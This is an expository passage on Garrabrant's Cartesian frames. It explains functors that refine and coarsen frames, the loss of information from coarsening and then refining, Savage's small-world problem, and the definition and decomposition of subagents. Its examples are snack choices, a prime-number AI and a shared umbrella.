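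Abel and colleagues argue philosophically about all four conditions and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work. They call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. Garrabrant's theorem concerns only observation, but it limits how much an arbitrary choice of description can change what an agent can observe. In any coarser description of the prime example that still records accuracy, the AI does not observe whether its own answer is accurate.

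## How can a coarse description be turned back into a detailed one?

Only one function leads from the detailed worlds to the coarse ones, but usually several lead back. In the snack example, p sends both apple and orange to 2, so 2 could become either fruit, while 3 can only become chocolate. A function q from V to W fills in the details correctly if p(q(v)) = v for every coarse world v, meaning that forgetting the details again returns the original world. There are two such functions in the snack example and sixteen in the prime-number example. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, Garrabrant accidentally swapped the directions and wrote that the unique function runs from the less refined worlds to the more refined ones, but Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give the correct direction.

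We could pick one q and apply the functor q°, which works like p°. If q turns 2 into an orange, the agent in the resulting frame can get an orange or chocolate but never an apple. Nothing in the coarse description justifies ruling out apples, and a q that turns 2 into an apple would rule out oranges instead. Garrabrant avoids this choice by putting all the candidate functions into a frame.

### Letting the environment fill in the details

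For the snacks, that frame has the coarse worlds as its rows and the two functions as its columns:

| | fruit means apple | fruit means orange |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | apple | orange |
| 3 | chocolate | chocolate |

In general, let C = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W whose agent has the coarse worlds as its options. The functor C° turns any frame (B, F, ⋆) over V into the frame (B, F × E, ⋄) over W, where

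b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

The agent keeps its set of options B. Each column is now a pair (f, e), where f combines with the agent's option to give a coarse world, as before, and e turns that coarse world into a detailed one.

Applying this to the reduced snack frame, which has two rows and two columns, gives

| | fruit only, apple | fruit only, orange | fruit and chocolate, apple | fruit and chocolate, orange |
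|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | apple | orange | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | apple | orange | apple | orange |

Apart from the names and order of the columns, this is the detailed snack frame that we coarsened. The functor recovers it because the environment already determined the missing detail, the kind of fruit in stock, in that frame.

C° also acts on morphisms. It sends a morphism (g, h) between two coarse frames to (g, h′), where h′(f, e) = (h(f), e). Because (g, h) is a morphism, b and h(f) produce the same coarse world as g(b) and f. Filling in that world with the same e gives the same detailed world, so (g, h′) is a morphism too.

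### Frames as sets of functions

The snack example works because each column of a frame is a function from the agent's options to worlds. Any set of functions from V to W therefore defines a frame over W with agent V, where the entry in row v and column q is q(v). We can also read a frame with no duplicate columns as the set of its columns. A set cannot contain the same function twice, so a frame with duplicate columns is equivalent, but not identical, to a frame built from a set of functions. Garrabrant notes that multisets, which allow repeats, would describe such frames exactly. We can also read the rows as functions from the environment's options to worlds.

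The functor p° is a special case of the new construction. Take the frame whose rows are the detailed worlds and whose only column has p(w) in row w. Its environment has a single element, so pairing it with the old columns adds no columns, and the functor replaces each w with p(w). If the frame has more than one column, each column defines a function, and the environment chooses which one to apply.

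Because of that extra choice, C° generally preserves only products, whereas p° preserves sums, products and duals. In a product, the environment picks which of two frames to play and then picks e, so it makes no difference whether we add the choice of e before or after combining the frames. In a sum, the agent picks which of two agents to be, and each column specifies what would happen in both frames. If we refine the two frames first, each gets its own e, whereas refining the sum adds only one.

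For example, take two copies of the frame whose single cell is 2. Their sum has two rows, both containing 2. Refining the sum gives two identical rows, "apple, orange", so the agent's choice has no effect. If we refine the copies before summing them, the sum has a column in which the first row gives an apple and the second an orange, so the agent's choice can determine the fruit.

Refining a frame does not preserve its dual, because transposing swaps the agent and the environment. If we transpose the single cell 2 and then refine it, the environment picks the fruit. If we refine it and then transpose it, the result has two rows and one column, so the agent picks the fruit. Garrabrant attributes these failures to the asymmetry of C°, which gives the new choice to the environment alone.

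### Refining and then coarsening

Garrabrant proves that if the columns of C are all the functions q with p(q(v)) = v, then refining a coarse frame D with C° and coarsening the result with p° gives a frame equivalent to D. Refining turns each entry b ⋆ f into q(b ⋆ f), and p turns that back into b ⋆ f. The result is the original matrix with as many copies of each column as there are functions q, and removing the extra copies leaves D. The proof requires p to be surjective. Otherwise some coarse world would have no detailed version, so no q would exist and the refined frame would have no columns.

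In the prime-number example, each of the four coarse worlds (PA, PI, NA and NI) can be hot or cold. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions that assign a temperature to each world, so the two columns of the coarse frame become 32. When we forget the temperature again, we have 16 copies each of the "prime" and "not prime" columns.

### Coarsening and then refining

The opposite order can lose information for good. Take the detailed prime-number frame, forget the temperature and then refine the result. Most of the 32 columns are duplicates, because in the "prime" columns it makes no difference what temperature q assigns to answers about nonprime numbers, and vice versa. Removing duplicate columns and rows leaves eight columns and four rows. In the column names below, the first letter is the temperature after an accurate answer and the second is the temperature after an inaccurate one:

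| | prime, HH | prime, HC | prime, CH | prime, CC | not prime, HH | not prime, HC | not prime, CH | not prime, CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer correctly | PAH | PAH | PAC | PAC | NAH | NAH | NAC | NAC |
| answer incorrectly | PIH | PIC | PIH | PIC | NIH | NIC | NIH | NIC |
| say "prime" | PAH | PAH | PAC | PAC | NIH | NIC | NIH | NIC |
| say "not prime" | PIH | PIC | PIH | PIC | NAH | NAH | NAC | NAC |

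In the original frame, the AI controlled its temperature, since it could compute and get hot or give a fixed answer and stay cold. Here every row contains both hot and cold worlds, so the AI can guarantee neither. It still has some influence on the temperature, because in the column "prime, HC" an accurate answer makes it hot and an inaccurate one leaves it cold. But the strategies "say 'prime', stay cold" and "say 'prime', waste energy" have become one row, and no later refinement can separate them.

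The AI can now also observe whether the number is prime, even though the worlds include the temperature again. This is because every column lies entirely inside or outside the set of prime worlds, and the four rows cover every combination of an accurate or inaccurate answer for primes with an accurate or inaccurate answer for other numbers.

The original frame and this one contain the same eight worlds. In the original, the AI could not observe primality because its temperature was tied to its method. Coarsening erased that tie. Refining restored the temperature but made it depend on the number and on the answer's accuracy instead of on how the AI arrived at the answer.

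The same reasoning covers any event that the coarse worlds can express. If an agent can observe such an event in a coarse frame, then for any a₀ and a₁ it has an option whose coarse results match theirs as the definition requires. Within a column of the refined frame, equal coarse worlds become equal detailed worlds, because the same q fills in both. The option therefore still works, so the agent can still observe the event after refining. Refining also never adds an observation of this kind, because by the theorem on coarsening, an agent that can observe the event in the refined frame can also observe it in the coarse one.

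The AI observes more in the refined frame than in the original, but by the usual reading of morphisms it is weaker. There is a morphism from the refined frame to the original, which sends each strategy to its hot version and each kind of number to the column in which every answer makes the AI hot. There is no morphism the other way, because the column "prime, HH" contains no cold worlds, so nothing in it could match a strategy of staying cold.

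The same loss is starker in the frame with the bears. If we forget whether the agent thinks about green or red and then refine, the agent still decides whether to walk, but its environment determines what the agent thinks about.

A column of a refined frame never contains two detailed versions of the same coarse world, since each q supplies only one. This is why the snack frame survives the round trip and the prime-number frame does not. The original "prime" column contains both PAH and PAC, which differ only in temperature. A second round trip changes nothing, because coarsening the refined frame returns the coarse frame that produced it.

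### Small worlds and large ones

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild link the task of moving between descriptions to Savage's problem of small worlds. In a small-world problem, the agent knows the possible states, acts and outcomes. The large-world problem is more detailed, and the agent may lack the concepts to consider it. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce approached Savage's problem by studying how to refine a decision problem. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild expect Cartesian frames to be philosophically useful here because the frames make it easy to change the level of description.

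In the coarse frame of the snack example, asking for chocolate is never worse than not asking, and it is better when chocolate is in stock. This no longer holds for the agent who prefers apples to chocolate and chocolate to oranges, but the refined frame C° has separate columns for the two fruits, so this agent can weigh them against each other. If an apple is worth 4, chocolate 3 and an orange 2, asking is better exactly when chocolate is more likely to be in stock alongside oranges than alongside apples.

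C° supplies the columns but not their probabilities. The three authors leave probabilities over environments to future work. Without these probabilities, the framework cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. They think adding utilities would be easier. They do not prove that the best act in a small world stays best in a larger one, and the snack example shows that this can fail without further conditions.

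Building C° also requires already having the set of detailed worlds and the function p, which an agent without the relevant concepts would not have. The functor leaves the agent's options unchanged, so if "carry an umbrella" covers two different acts in a fuller description, C° cannot separate them. The functor therefore suits cases like the snacks, where the missing details are about the environment, but can misrepresent cases like the AI, where they are partly about the agent's own conduct.

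### From filling in details to subagents

The definition of C° requires only that the worlds of the coarse frame be the options of C's agent, so those "worlds" can be anything, including the options of a team. Garrabrant uses this to define when one agent is part of another. For frames C and D over W, C is a *subagent* of D if there is a frame Z, whose entries are options of D's agent, such that C is equivalent to D°(Z). In other words, C's agent plays a game Z that settles which option D's agent takes, and D then determines what happens in the world.

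Suppose that Alice and Bob are going for a walk without knowing the weather. As a team, they have the frame C₁, with the options "umbrella" and "none". They have an umbrella if at least one of them brings one, so the game between them is

| Z | Bob brings one | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice brings one | umbrella | umbrella |
| Alice doesn't | umbrella | none |

Applying the functor C₁° to Z gives Alice's own frame, in which Bob is part of the environment along with the weather:

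| Alice | Bob brings one, rain | Bob brings one, sun | Bob doesn't, rain | Bob doesn't, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brings one | ur | us | ur | us |
| doesn't | ur | us | nr | ns |

The team controls whether it has an umbrella. Alice and Bob can each ensure that it has one, but neither alone can ensure that it doesn't.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild hope this will help with the old question of whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. Some earlier work counts a group as rational if its members succeed, without giving the group any options of its own. Social choice theory compares a group's preferences with its members' preferences, but over the same set of alternatives. In a Cartesian frame, the group is an agent whose options can differ from its members' options, so one could apply the same standard of rationality to both.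 That, too, would require adding utilities and usually probabilities.

Equivalently, C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D such that h(f) = e. For Alice, two morphisms are enough, one for each of Bob's options. If Bob brings an umbrella, g sends both of Alice's options to the team's option "umbrella". If he doesn't, g sends "brings one" to "umbrella" and "doesn't" to "none". In both cases, h pairs the weather with what Bob does.

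### Teammates and commitments

Alice is a *multiplicative* subagent of the team, which means that every option of the team appears somewhere in Z. An agent's later self can likewise be a multiplicative subagent of the whole agent. This happens in the prime-number example when we externalise the AI's first decision, because all six strategies appear in the game between that decision and the AI's later ones.

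An *additive* subagent is an agent that has committed to only some of its options. Z then has a single column, which lists the remaining options. Suppose the agent of C₂, which learns the weather before deciding, commits to ignoring it. Then Z contains only "umbrella" and "none", and C₂°(Z) is equivalent to C₁. The committed agent faces the same weather but has two rows instead of four. It can no longer observe rain, because it has given up the policies that depend on rain. The environment contains no teammate, so a single morphism from C₁ to C₂ covers all of C₁'s columns.

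By the *decomposition theorem*, one agent is a subagent of another exactly when it is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of the other. Suppose Alice and Bob do learn the weather, so that their team has the frame C₂, but agree to ignore it and play the game Z above. Alice is then a subagent of the C₂ team. The agent in between is C₁, the team once it has committed to ignoring the weather, and Alice is a member of that team.

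The proof follows the same steps for any subagent. It keeps only the larger agent's options that appear in the game Z and deletes the larger agent's other rows, which gives an agent that has made a commitment. Every remaining option appears in Z, so the subagent is a multiplicative subagent of this agent. Deleting the other rows does not change D°(Z), because they do not appear in Z. Conversely, both special relations are cases of the general one, and a subagent of a subagent is again a subagent.

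A subagent need not be weaker than the agent it belongs to. Suppose Alice can bring the umbrella, veto it, or leave the decision to Bob. She is still a member of the team, so she is a subagent of C₁. If she commits never to leave the decision to Bob, his columns become duplicates and her frame reduces to C₁. So the team is also a subagent of Alice, although the two frames are not equivalent.
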